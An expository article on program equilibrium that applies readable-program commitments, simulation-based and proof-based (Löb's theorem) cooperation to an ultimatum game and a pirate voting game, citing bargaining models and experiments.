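The main idea of the proof is to start with any outcome that gives both parties at least their minimums. Each party submits a program that plays its part in that outcome if the other party's program matches its own, and otherwise plays the strategy that holds the other party to its minimum. If both submit this program, they get the chosen outcome. A party that submits anything else gets at most its minimum, which is no more than the chosen outcome would have given it.

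No equilibrium can give a party less than its minimum, either. In Kalai and colleagues' model, each party can decline to commit and play the base game directly, and the other side's device cannot react to that party's move. The other side's move is then fixed, and the best reply to it earns at least the minimum.

Some average payoffs are possible only if the parties randomise together. Suppose two parties can each fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one gives way, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. To average 5 each, they need a shared coin toss to decide who gives way. If each randomises separately, the best equal average is only 3⅛. Tennenholtz's version of the theorem covers games with any number of players, but only outcomes that the players can produce by randomising separately.

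Kalai and colleagues build the coin toss into the devices. Each party submits a description of the lottery it wants, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback strategy. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. A party that picks its number uniformly at random makes every fractional part equally likely, whatever number the other picks, so neither can bias the draw. If the descriptions differ, each party plays its fallback strategy, chosen to hold the other to its minimum. In some games the punishment must be random, because a deviator that knew the exact punishment could avoid it. The parties therefore draw their fallbacks before submitting, and no device in the set can react to the other side's fallback.

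### The $10 game played by programs

In the $10 game, the proposer's program reads the responder's code and outputs an offer from $1 to $9. The responder's program reads the proposer's code, receives the offer, and outputs "accept" or "reject".

The responder can guarantee itself $1 by submitting a program that accepts every offer, since the proposer has to offer at least that much. The responder can't guarantee itself more, because the proposer's program may offer $1 whatever program the responder submits. The proposer can't guarantee itself more than $0, because the responder's program may reject every offer.

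To support an even split, both parties can submit the same text, with instructions for each role:

```
if the other program's code is identical to mine:
    as proposer, offer $5
    as responder, accept
otherwise:
    as proposer, offer $1
    as responder, reject every offer
```

Tennenholtz uses the same arrangement, in which each program is told which player it represents. Howard points out that two programs can recognise each other without either recognising itself, so the parties could also use two different texts.

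| Programs submitted | Offer and answer | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both submit the program above | $5, accepted | $5 | $5 |
| Only the proposer submits something else | Any offer, rejected | $0 | $0 |
| Only the responder submits something else, and it accepts $1 | $1, accepted | $9 | $1 |
| Only the responder submits something else, and it rejects $1 | $1, rejected | $0 | $0 |

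The proposer would lose $5 by deviating and the responder would lose at least $4, so the pair is a program equilibrium. A responder that switched to a program demanding $9 would gain nothing, because the proposer's program would offer it $1. The proposer in the earlier one-sided example gave in to that demand because it could choose its most profitable offer after reading the responder's policy, whereas here the proposer has also committed itself.

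The same program supports any other whole-dollar split if we replace the $5 with an amount s from 1 to 9. The proposer gets 10 − s dollars by complying, which is at least $1, and nothing by deviating. The responder gets s dollars by complying and at most $1 by deviating. When s is 1, the responder could get the same $1 by deviating, but a Nash equilibrium requires only that it cannot gain by doing so.

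Lotteries also allow average payoffs that fall between whole dollars. Kalai and colleagues describe a lottery in which each party writes 1 or 2 and seals it in an envelope. In the $10 game, the parties could agree that the responder gets $4 if the numbers match and $5 if they differ. If both choose at random, the responder gets $4.50 on average, and neither party can raise its average payoff by favouring one number.

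### Credible refusals without new splits

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, readable programs make mutual cooperation, a Pareto-efficient outcome, possible in equilibrium. The $10 game has nine whole-dollar splits, all Pareto-efficient because each uses up the whole $10. All nine were already Nash equilibria of the ordinary game, so readable programs add no new ones. Lotteries only let the parties mix these splits.

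Programs do undermine the argument for choosing one of the nine. Backward induction singled out the lopsided split because a responder that had received a low offer would accept it, but a responder that has submitted a program cannot revise it once the offer arrives. The parties make all their choices when they submit their programs, so subgame perfection rules out nothing here.

In the ordinary game, accepting every offer never earns the responder less than refusing low offers, and sometimes earns it more, so a cautious responder might accept everything. This is another argument for the lopsided split, and it doesn't depend on a later choice. It fails if the proposer reads the responder's program and makes the smallest offer that program accepts, as in the one-sided case, because refusing low offers can then bring a larger one.

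The lopsided split is still an equilibrium, and so is every other split. Even programs that ignore each other's code can support any of them. Knowing that the parties are rational, care only about money and can read each other's programs is not enough to predict how they will divide the $10.

Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts. The buyer and the seller can each sign any contract, but a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Many contracts would be equilibria, and the two would be unlikely to pick the same one without talking first. Kalai and colleagues expect that parties who can talk usually will, even if nothing they say is binding. Talking helps them coordinate, but it does not determine which contract they agree on. The buyer and the seller may each argue for the contract that suits their own side best, and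 they may fail to reach any of the equilibria.

### Equilibria that waste money

Some program equilibria leave both parties worse off than they need to be. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one, but it is also an equilibrium of the ordinary game. In the $10 game, readable programs create wasteful equilibria that the ordinary game does not have.

In any Nash equilibrium of the ordinary $10 game, the responder accepts every offer that the proposer might actually make, so the players always divide the full $10. If the responder ever rejected one of these offers, it could gain by always accepting it, since every offer is worth at least $1.

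In a variant of the even-split program, a responder facing matching code accepts the $5 with probability one half, so each party gets $2.50 on average. The responder would like to accept every time, but a program that did so would have different code, and the proposer's program would offer it $1. If the proposer submits any other program, the responder's program rejects its offer. Both would be better off if they switched to the original program together, but neither can gain by switching alone.

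More generally, an offer of y dollars that the responder accepts with probability q can be an equilibrium outcome whenever qy is at least 1, because the responder's average payoff of qy dollars is then no less than its minimum. If y is 5 and q is 1/5, each party averages $1. If y is 9 and q is 1/9, the responder averages $1 and the proposer about 11 cents, so nearly $9 of the $10 is wasted on average.

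The responder cannot reject every offer in equilibrium, because the minimum offer is $1 and the responder can secure that much by accepting everything. If the proposer could offer nothing, the responder's guaranteed minimum would be zero, and a proposer's program that always offered nothing would be in equilibrium with a responder's program that always refused.

Kalai and colleagues suggest it may be desirable to design sets of commitment devices that allow only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones. In the preliminary draft *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) proposes a procedure that guarantees efficiency in finite games where the parties move in turn and can see every earlier move. In each of up to K rounds, the parties announce commitments in a fixed order and then vote on them. The commitments take effect only if everyone votes yes. If every round fails, the parties play the original game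 without commitments.

Since any party can veto a round, adding a round can't make anyone worse off in equilibrium. Xiong shows that an extra round makes them better off as long as the outcome is still inefficient. Payoffs can't rise forever, so with enough rounds the outcome must be efficient. The proof uses backward induction. The result that every equilibrium is efficient also uses a condition that rules out certain ties in payoffs.

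In the $10 game, this procedure prevents waste by bringing back the lopsided split. If the voting fails, the parties play the ordinary game, in which backward induction gives the proposer $9 and the responder $1. The responder can announce that it will refuse anything below $5, but the announcement is binding only if the proposer votes yes, and the proposer gets more by voting no.

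## Five pirates with readable votes

The proposer in the ultimatum game needs the responder's consent. In the pirate game, A needs only two of the other four votes, so A can ignore a pirate whose visible policy is to demand too much.

Suppose B, C, D and E each fix a policy for voting on A's proposal, and A reads all four before making the proposal. These policies then determine the votes. If the proposal fails, A drowns and the others carry on under the ordinary rules, which give B 99 coins, D 1, and C and E nothing. How much A can keep depends on the kind of policy the voters use.

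### Thresholds and undercutting

The simplest policy is an acceptance threshold. Suppose the other four pirates each have a threshold of 20 coins. A can pay two of them 20 coins each, give the other two nothing and keep 60. Meeting all four thresholds would leave A with 20.

A pirate who gets nothing could do better by asking for 19, because A would then be sure to buy that vote. If A chooses at random between equally cheap votes, the pirates have a reason to undercut each other even before they know who will miss out. With all four thresholds at *t*, each pirate has an even chance of selling and so expects *t*/2 coins, whereas a pirate who asks for *t* − 1 is certain to sell and gets *t* − 1 coins.

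| Threshold of all four voters | Average coins for each voter | Coins for one voter who asks for one less | Coins A keeps if nobody undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 19 | 60 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 80 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 94 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 96 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 98 |

A pirate gains by undercutting the others whenever *t* is more than 2. Raising a threshold never helps, because A can still buy three cheaper votes. The thresholds are therefore stable only at two coins, which leaves A with 96, or at one, which leaves A with 98. If A breaks ties in a known order instead, only one coin is stable, since a pirate who was sure to miss out at two coins would ask for one.

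B also joins the undercutting, although B's vote costs 100 coins in the ordinary game. B would get 99 coins if A drowned, but B cannot bring that about alone while the others are selling their votes cheaply. Holding out gets B nothing, whereas a threshold of one coin gives B a chance of getting one. If A buys B's vote, B's policy is to accept the single coin, even though refusing at that point would get B 99.

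Two other sets of thresholds are Nash equilibria, for the same reason that allowed odd results in the ordinary voting game. If all four pirates accept zero, A keeps everything, and nobody gains by asking for a coin because A can win with the other pirates' votes. If all four refuse every offer, A drowns, and no single pirate can prevent it by agreeing to sell a vote. Neither case is very plausible, because a pirate who accepts zero would never do worse by asking for one coin instead. Among threshold policies, the same is true of C or E if they refuse every offer.

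A lone responder with a visible threshold of $9 can get $9 because the proposer has no one else to deal with. Among the pirates, the same policy fails because the proposer can buy other votes. In a game with ten pirates, for example, the first needs only four votes besides its own. A reader of The Big Questions suggested that the other nine could make the first give everything away by each refusing less than 11 coins, but if the first pirate can read those thresholds, it can buy four votes for 44 coins and keep 56.

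Another reader of The Big Questions proposed an equilibrium in which every pirate refuses anything less than all 100 coins. Six of the ten pirates drown, and the seventh survives by giving all the gold to the eighth. This equilibrium depends on the seventh pirate's proposal being fixed as well. If the seventh can respond to the others' policies, the ninth can ask for 99 coins, and the seventh will pay that and keep one.

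### Majority and unanimity in published models

The split in which A keeps 60 coins also appears, for a different reason, in a well-known model of bargaining in parliaments. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models members who take turns proposing how to divide a benefit, with a majority needed to accept. In the standard version, a random draw picks each proposer. With five equally placed members who don't mind waiting, each can expect about a fifth of the benefit if the current proposal fails, so a member offered less would rather wait for the next one. The proposer therefore offers about 20 percent to each of two others and keeps about 60 percent. C and E can't gain by waiting in this way, since they get nothing if A drowns.

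*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) adds visible commitments to this model. Before each round, every player can announce a minimum share. Each announcement becomes binding with probability ρ, everyone learns which ones are binding, and a random draw then picks the proposer. If the proposal fails, a new round begins, with future payoffs discounted by a factor δ.

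Miettinen and Vanberg prove that under any rule short of unanimity, no player commits to demanding more than they would expect to get by waiting, and the players agree at once. As with the pirates, proposers leave out the voters who demand the most, so those voters have reason to undercut the others. The result holds even when all but one player must consent. If only one round matters, the proposer takes everything.

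The result applies to equilibria in which players follow the same plan in every round, whatever happened before. It also assumes that commitments can only make a vote more expensive, because a player who isn't bound to refuse still votes in its own interest. Under that rule, B would not sell to A for less than 100 coins, so C, D and E would compete for two places. They could sustain a price of three coins per vote, because a two-thirds chance of getting three is worth the same as getting two for certain. A would then keep 94.

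Under unanimity, players don't compete to be included in the deal, because the proposer cannot leave anyone out. Miettinen and Vanberg find that there is always an equilibrium in which everyone demands so much that agreement is possible only if at most one commitment binds. If there are three players, the discount factor δ is 0.9 and each commitment binds with probability ρ = 0.5, their formulas imply that each player demands about 45 percent and half of all rounds end without agreement. An equilibrium in which each player demands one third and they agree immediately exists only if ρ is at least √(2/5), or about 0.63. This threshold is higher with more players.

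### Competing responders in the laboratory

Experiments show that people also accept much less when someone else could accept in their place. In *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008) had students in Zurich play an ultimatum game over 100 units with one, two or five responders. All the responders saw the same offer and answered at the same time. If several accepted, a random draw decided who received it. The offer failed only if all the responders refused.

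| Number of responders | Average accepted offer, all 20 rounds | Average accepted offer, last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| 2 | 25.5 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 13.8 |

If everyone cared only about money, adding responders would make no difference, because a lone responder would already accept one unit. Fischbacher and colleagues attribute the decline to two effects that arise when people dislike unequal splits. The first is that with more responders, at least one is more likely to accept a low offer. If half of responders refuse anything below 30, an offer of 20 fails half the time with one responder but only about 3 percent of the time with five.

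The second effect is on what each responder believes the others will do. Someone who refuses a low offer to prevent an unfair split has less reason to do so if another responder will accept it anyway. In the experiment, every lone responder refused offers below 10, while between 50 and 78 percent of responders refused them when there was competition. A model in which responders are selfish but make mistakes predicts the opposite change, because refusing by mistake costs a responder less when they might not have received the offer anyway.

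These responders could not publish a threshold, so the experiment did not test undercutting directly. The sum to be divided was also small, worth between 2.40 and 7.20 Swiss francs per round. The experiment does show that resistance to low offers depends partly on having a veto, which the lone responder has and a single pirate facing A does not.

Majority bargaining experiments have produced broadly similar results. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found that proposers took a larger share than the partners whose votes they bought. When members could not amend a proposal, groups moved towards paying only as many partners as the proposal needed to pass. Miettinen and Vanberg also cite a 2018 experiment by Miller, Montero and Vanberg in which proposers tended to leave out the more expensive players.

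### Votes that depend on the whole division

Undercutting works because a pirate with a threshold doesn't care what A gives anyone else. Suppose instead that B, C, D and E each commit to voting yes if all five pirates get 20 coins each, and no otherwise. A can no longer win by paying only two of them. If A offered C and E 20 coins each and kept 60, only A would vote yes, so A has to propose the even split to avoid drowning.

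No voter gains by changing policy alone. If E switches to accepting any offer of 21 or more, a greedier proposal from A can win only two votes, A's and E's, and it needs three. If E refuses even the equal split, the split still passes with the votes of A, B, C and D. B would prefer A to drown but cannot block the proposal alone. The four policies, together with A's best reply to them, form a Nash equilibrium.

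The same method can support other divisions. If the four voters accept only a plan that gives each of them 25 coins, A proposes it and survives with no coins. They could also insist that A keep all 100, and no single voter could change the result.

In the ordinary pirate game, similar policies supported every division, but a theorist could exclude them by ruling out weakly dominated votes. As in the $10 game, that argument fails when the proposer reads the policies first, because a stricter policy can earn the voter more. Suppose B and D refuse everything and C accepts anything, so A needs E's vote. If E accepts one coin, A will offer one coin, but if E accepts only the even split, A has to propose that and E gets 20.

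The low thresholds also remain an equilibrium. If the other three pirates sell their votes for one coin each, a pirate who insists on an even split misses out. Moving from one equilibrium to the other requires several voters to change their policies together.

Three voters are enough to force the even split, but their agreement is easier to break than one among all four. Suppose B sells its vote for one coin while C, D and E insist on 20 for everyone. A and B have only two votes between them, so A must propose the even split. If E changes its policy and asks for 78 coins, A can give E 78 and B 1, pass the plan with their votes and keep 21, one more than under the even split. E gains 58 coins by defecting. If B had also joined the agreement, A would need two defectors.

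In a program game, the three voters can protect their agreement by submitting programs that read each other as well as the proposal. C's and D's programs could reject anything less than the even split if E's program does too, but accept one coin if it doesn't. If E then asked for 78 coins, A would buy the votes of two of B, C and D for one coin each, and E would get nothing.

Older work on repeated voting reached a similar result without readable policies. According to *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011), a set of online study notes on Baron and Ferejohn's model, n members can support any division if n is at least 5 and δ is greater than (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is 7/8 for five members. The notes list two problems with this result: members would need to know the full history of play, and a member who was indifferent about carrying out a punishment might not do it. A fixed, readable policy avoids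 both problems because it takes effect in the current vote and leaves its owner no later choice.

### Groups that change their policies together

The even split withstands any single defector, but not two who act together. If C and E both switch to selling their votes, A can pass a plan with their support and give B and D nothing. C could ask for 40 coins and E for 39, leaving A with 21, so all three would get more than the 20 they receive under the even split. If A also joined the agreement in advance, the three could divide the gold differently, for example with 34 coins for A and 33 each for C and E.

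Program equilibrium doesn't rule this out because, like Nash equilibrium, it requires only that no party can gain by switching programs alone. When C alone submits a different program, the other programs can detect the change and keep C from gaining. When A, C and E switch together, B's and D's programs can also detect it, but their two votes cannot stop a plan that already has three.

Any three pirates can take all the gold if they fix their policies together. If A is one of them, A proposes their division and the other two vote for it. If A is not one of them, the three vote against every other division. A can then win at most one other vote for a different plan, so A must propose their division to survive.

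Every division is vulnerable to this. In any division of 100 coins among five pirates, the three with the least have at most 60 between them, because they cannot average more than the overall average of 20. If they take all 100, they gain at least 40 coins, enough to give each at least 13 more than before. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core. The core is the set of outcomes that no group could improve on for all its members by acting together.

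| Pirates who change their policies | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, even split | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A, C and E | 34 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| B, C and D | 0 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 0 |
| A, B and E | 33 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| C, D and E | 0 | 0 | 33 | 33 | 34 |

In every row after the first, all three pirates who change their policies get more than in the row above. The two pirates left with nothing can always attract a third by offering one extra coin, so the sequence can continue indefinitely.

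Voting theorists knew about this instability before anyone considered readable programs. Baron and Ferejohn note that the standard model, which leaves out a legislature's rules, has no equilibrium in the setting they study. They therefore model the order in which members propose and vote. The pirate game also specifies this order, which gives A a large advantage when voters cannot make arrangements beforehand. If the voters can fix policies together before A proposes, the order of proposals no longer determines the division. The division then depends largely on which pirates can reach an agreement, and on whether those left out have time to make another one before the policies become final.

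## How programs can read each other: comparison, simulation and proof

The even-split program for the $10 game makes a deal only with an exact copy of itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a single added comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores, is enough to prevent a match. A Python program won't match a C++ program either, even if both carry out the same instructions. In either case, both parties would get nothing, although each submitted a program for splitting the money evenly.

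A party could give its program a list of other programs' texts to accept. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that someone would have to decide in advance which programs belong on the list, and that the program would reject any suitable partner missing from it. A better approach would be for the program to check what the other program will do, however it is written, either by running it or by proving something about it.

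Both methods fit into the even-split program if we replace its first line:

```
if this program verifies that the other will agree to 5-5:
    as proposer, offer $5
    as responder, accept $5 and nothing else
otherwise:
    as proposer, offer $1
    as responder, reject every offer
```

A program agrees to 5-5 if it follows the first set of instructions, and refuses if it follows the second. Suppose for now that the responder's program has to choose between the two sets before the offer arrives, so that both programs face the same problem.

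### Running the other program

The obvious way to find out what a program will do is to simulate it by running a copy. But if two programs both start by simulating each other, neither finishes, because each simulation starts another one.

A responder that can wait for the offer avoids the problem. Its program can accept $5 and reject anything less without reading the proposer's code, so the proposer's program needs to run only one simulation. Parties that must decide at the same time can't do this.

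Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution for the Prisoner's Dilemma in 2019, which is to let the program sometimes act without simulating anything. In the $10 game, with a chance of 5 percent, it would look like this:

```
with probability 5 percent:
    agree to 5-5
otherwise:
    run the other program against this one
    agree to 5-5 if it agrees, and refuse if it does not
```

Each program in the chain of simulations now has a 5 percent chance of ending the chain by agreeing at once. The program simulating it then agrees too, and so on back to the start, so both parties' programs agree every time.

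The chance that a chain goes at least n simulations deep is 0.95ⁿ. Adding these chances for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives an average depth of 0.95/0.05 = 19 simulations. Fewer than one chain in a hundred reaches a depth of 90. If the chance of stopping at each step were 1 percent instead of 5, the average depth would be 99.

A larger chance makes the chains shorter but can reward cheating. In Howard's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always defects against this kind of program gets 3 points in the 5 percent of cases where the program cooperates without looking, and 1 point otherwise. That averages 1.1 points, compared with 2 for cooperating. Defecting would score higher only if the chance were above one half. In the $10 game, cheating gains nothing however large the chance is, because the responder's program accepts only $5 and the proposer's program never offers more than $5.

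### Simulation with more than two parties

Oesterheld's program doesn't extend easily to three parties. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show what happens if each program simulates both of the others 95 percent of the time. On average, the first program starts 1.9 simulations, those start 3.61 more, and the number keeps growing at each level. By their formula, the process has about a 5 percent chance of finishing.

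Programs can avoid simulating each other forever if each one decides at the start how deep its simulations may go. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below 0.05. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed. Each simulated program then gets a lower count, so the process must end. The programs also need to store their results, or they would repeat the same simulations so often that the average running time would be infinite.

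The counts work like the rounds of a repeated game. A program with a count of 3 has access to what every program did at counts of 0, 1 and 2, and can punish whichever one defected first. Oesterheld's original program has access only to the step immediately before its own.

How much these programs can achieve depends on whether they all read the same random sequence. For the case where they do, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem much like the one for code comparison, including payoffs that require the parties to randomise together. The difference is that each party must get strictly more than its minimum.

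Some of these outcomes can't be reached without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a different pirate game, in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third does. A lawyer hired by only one pirate can't stop a defector, so the other two have to act together to punish the defector.

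Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. Each of the other two pirates' programs has a 3/4 chance of detecting this in its own simulations. Because they use separate random numbers, the probability that both detect it and hire lawyers is only 9/16. The first pirate then averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the other two punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. With a shared random sequence, they would detect the defection together, and they could also treat any use of private random numbers as a defection.

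Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that learn about each other only by running each other cannot sustain full cooperation in this game, provided they don't punish by refusing to finish. The problem does not arise in games such as Howard's Prisoner's Dilemma, where each party's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each party's move. In these games, the programs can support any outcome that the parties can reach by randomising separately and that gives each of them more than its minimum.

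Even with two parties, one simulation may not be enough. In another of their examples, the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player, who receives double the amount. The second player can then return $4 and keep $2, or keep all $6. Suppose the first player's program simulates the second player's once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4. A second player that keeps everything a quarter of the time passes this check three times in four and averages $2.25, compared with $2 for always being fair. If the first player's program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the same strategy averages about $1.69, and no rate of cheating averages more than $2.

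### Proving what the other program will do

A program can search for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do instead of running it. Statements about computer programs can be translated into statements about whole numbers, so the usual axioms of arithmetic are enough for such proofs. Barasz and colleagues studied a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. They called it FairBot, but later work calls it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". If the axioms prove only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

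A DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. When two of them meet, each proof seems to depend on the other, so it seems that both searches must fail. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked what two DupocBots would do, and that all of them, like him, got it wrong at first.

The two programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □p means that p has a proof. By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if □p, then p", they also prove p.

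To apply this to the $10 game, let A be the statement that the proposer's program offers $5, and B the statement that the responder's program accepts $5. Each program searches for a proof of the other's statement. The argument that Barasz and colleagues give for the Prisoner's Dilemma then goes as follows:

1. The proposer's program offers $5 if it finds a proof of B, so □B implies A. In the same way, □A implies B.
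2. So if A and B both have proofs, A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" also provides a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
5. Everything up to this point can itself be proved from the axioms. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" therefore has a proof.

Both searches succeed, so the proposer's program offers $5 and the responder's accepts. If no proof existed, both programs could consistently refuse, but Löb's theorem shows that a proof exists.

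*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines why the theorem works. The argument uses the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will agree." If the sentence has a proof, the programs can also prove that it has one, and combining the two proofs gives them a proof that both will agree. Finding that proof makes them agree. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs will agree, which is what the sentence states. This reasoning is therefore a proof of the sentence, so both programs agree.

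### Limits on the length of proofs

A real program can't search through every possible proof, so it has to stop at some length, say k characters. Löb's original theorem has no such limit, and Critch proved a version that does. Let p(k) be a statement about programs whose limit is k. Suppose the axioms prove that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof within the limit, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. Two DupocBots with a large enough limit therefore still cooperate.

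If the limit is too small, the searches fail and both programs defect. Critch and colleagues note that 10 characters would not be enough even to prove that a program which always defects will defect. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be plenty. The bounded theorem shows that a threshold exists for two DupocBots but does not give its value.

Searching for a proof also takes time, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof if a program tries every string in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try promising proofs first. Two programs that both began with the proof of their own cooperation would finish almost immediately. Critch and colleagues list building such a pair on an ordinary computer as an open problem.

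A more serious difficulty is that some programs are hard to prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues give large neural networks as an example, and prefer simulation partly because it only requires running the other program. DupocBot does not cooperate with a program it can't analyse, even if that program would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see some benefit in this, because it rewards parties for making their programs easy to understand.

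Programs can also use proofs to cooperate when their behavior is probabilistic. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other will cooperate with probability at least q. If the limits on their proof searches are large enough, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90 percent when q is 95 percent.

### Programs that agree unless they find a reason not to

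DupocBot has a mirror image called CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which defects only if it can prove that the other program will defect. Critch and colleagues show that two CupodBots with large enough limits on proof length defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

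The same thing happens in the $10 game if each program agrees to 5-5 unless it can prove that the other will refuse. A proof that both will refuse would make both refuse, so the proposer's program offers $1 and the responder's program rejects it. Both get nothing, whereas they would split the money evenly if each agreed only after proving that the other would agree.

Critch and colleagues draw a practical lesson for institutions such as companies. Before two institutions show each other how they work, each should adopt a policy of cooperating when it is confident that the other will, rather than cooperating until it has evidence against the other. They suggest that the two could then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Each side's policy would make the prediction come true, even though the statement would not be a contract.

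Another of their programs cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's. Two such programs cooperate with each other rather than deadlocking, even though each makes its cooperation conditional on the other's. They also cooperate with DupocBot.

These programs are easy to misjudge. Critch and colleagues also describe one that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection, and they say it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong. The program looks for a proof that at least one of the two will defect. Finding such a proof makes it defect, which makes the statement true whatever the other program does. By Löb's theorem the proof exists, so with a large enough limit the program defects against everyone.

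### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but they conjectured that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate. The programs may not be perfect mirror images, because their proof-checkers do not swap cooperation and defection. If they were, one could argue that they must make opposite moves, and that DupocBot must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector.

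Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026 by specifying a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. The system has one symbol for cooperation and one for defection. Its axioms require one symbol to stand for 0 and the other for 1, but don't specify which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout any valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. Whenever one program's search succeeds, so does the corresponding search by its mirror image, so the two programs must make opposite moves against each other. The rest of the argument then holds, and DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates, whatever limit they share on proof length.

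The team checked the result with Lean, software that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but the result does not depend on trusting them, because Lean checks each proof. The result applies to this particular proof system, and other systems may lack the symmetry the argument relies on.

In this pairing both searches fail, so each program takes its default action. CupodBot cooperates because it finds no proof of defection, but DupocBot can't prove that this will happen. Proving that a search will fail can take a longer proof than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues leave several other pairings undecided for this reason. One involves a program that cooperates with everything except CupodBot. That program cooperates with DupocBot, but nobody knows whether DupocBot can prove this within its limit.

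A similar mismatch could waste the money in the $10 game. If the proposer's program agrees by default and the responder's program requires proof, the proposer may offer $5 to a responder that is already set to refuse. The mirror-image argument doesn't directly apply, because making an offer and accepting one are different actions.

### Agreement between differently written programs

The proof that two programs agree to 5-5 uses only the fact that each agrees if it can prove that the other will, so the programs don't need to have the same code. Barasz and colleagues point out that they can be in different languages and can even use different proof systems, as long as both systems include a common core strong enough for the argument. Critch proves a general version with limits on the length of proofs. If the limits are large enough, any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a short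 enough proof of the other's cooperation will cooperate with each other.

A program that simulates can also reach agreement with one that searches for proofs, as Oesterheld shows for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the proposer's program simulates and the responder's program demands proof. Let A be the statement that the proposer's program offers $5, and B the statement that the responder's program accepts $5. B implies A, because if the responder's program accepts, the proposer's program offers $5 whether it simulates the acceptance or agrees without simulating. The responder's program accepts if it can prove A, so □A ("A is provable") implies B. Therefore □A implies A, and by Löb's theorem A has a proof. The responder's program finds this proof and accepts.

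A program that requires identical code cannot reach a deal with one that uses simulation or proof. It rejects any other kind of program, and the other program correctly concludes that it will be rejected.

Extra conditions can also prevent agreement. DupocBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed a variant, PrudentBot, that also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. Oesterheld's simulating program fails this test because 5 percent of the time it cooperates without running a simulation. In his later paper, Oesterheld shows that the two cooperate if PrudentBot requires only a 95 percent probability of defection. In the $10 game, a proposer's program could likewise check whether the responder would accept $1 from anyone before offering it $5.

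All of these agreements depend on the two programs being written for compatible splits. Suppose the proposer's program is written for a split of $7 to the proposer and $3 to the responder. It offers $3 if it can prove that the responder's program will accept $3, and otherwise offers $1. The responder's program is still written for a 5-5 split, so it accepts $5 if it can prove that the proposer's program will offer $5, and otherwise rejects everything. The proposer's program never offers $5, and the responder's program never accepts $3. Since the axioms prove only true statements, neither program finds the proof it needs. The proposer's program offers $1, the responder's rejects it, and both parties get nothing.

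Simulation doesn't help when the two programs aim for different splits. A simulating program that aims for 7-3 would, 5 percent of the time, offer $3 without first simulating the responder's program, but a responder's program that aims for 5-5 would reject that offer too.

| Proposer's program | Responder's program | Offer and answer | Each party gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares code, aims at 5-5 | Identical text | $5, accepted | $5 |
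| Compares code, aims at 5-5 | Same text with one comment changed | $1, rejected | $0 |
| Compares code, aims at 5-5 | Searches for a proof, aims at 5-5 | $1, rejected | $0 |
| Simulates, aims at 5-5 | Searches for a proof, aims at 5-5 | $5, accepted | $5 |
| Searches for a proof, aims at 7-3 | Searches for a proof, aims at 5-5 | $1, rejected | $0 |
| Simulates, aims at 7-3 | Searches for a proof, aims at 5-5 | $1 or $3, rejected | $0 |

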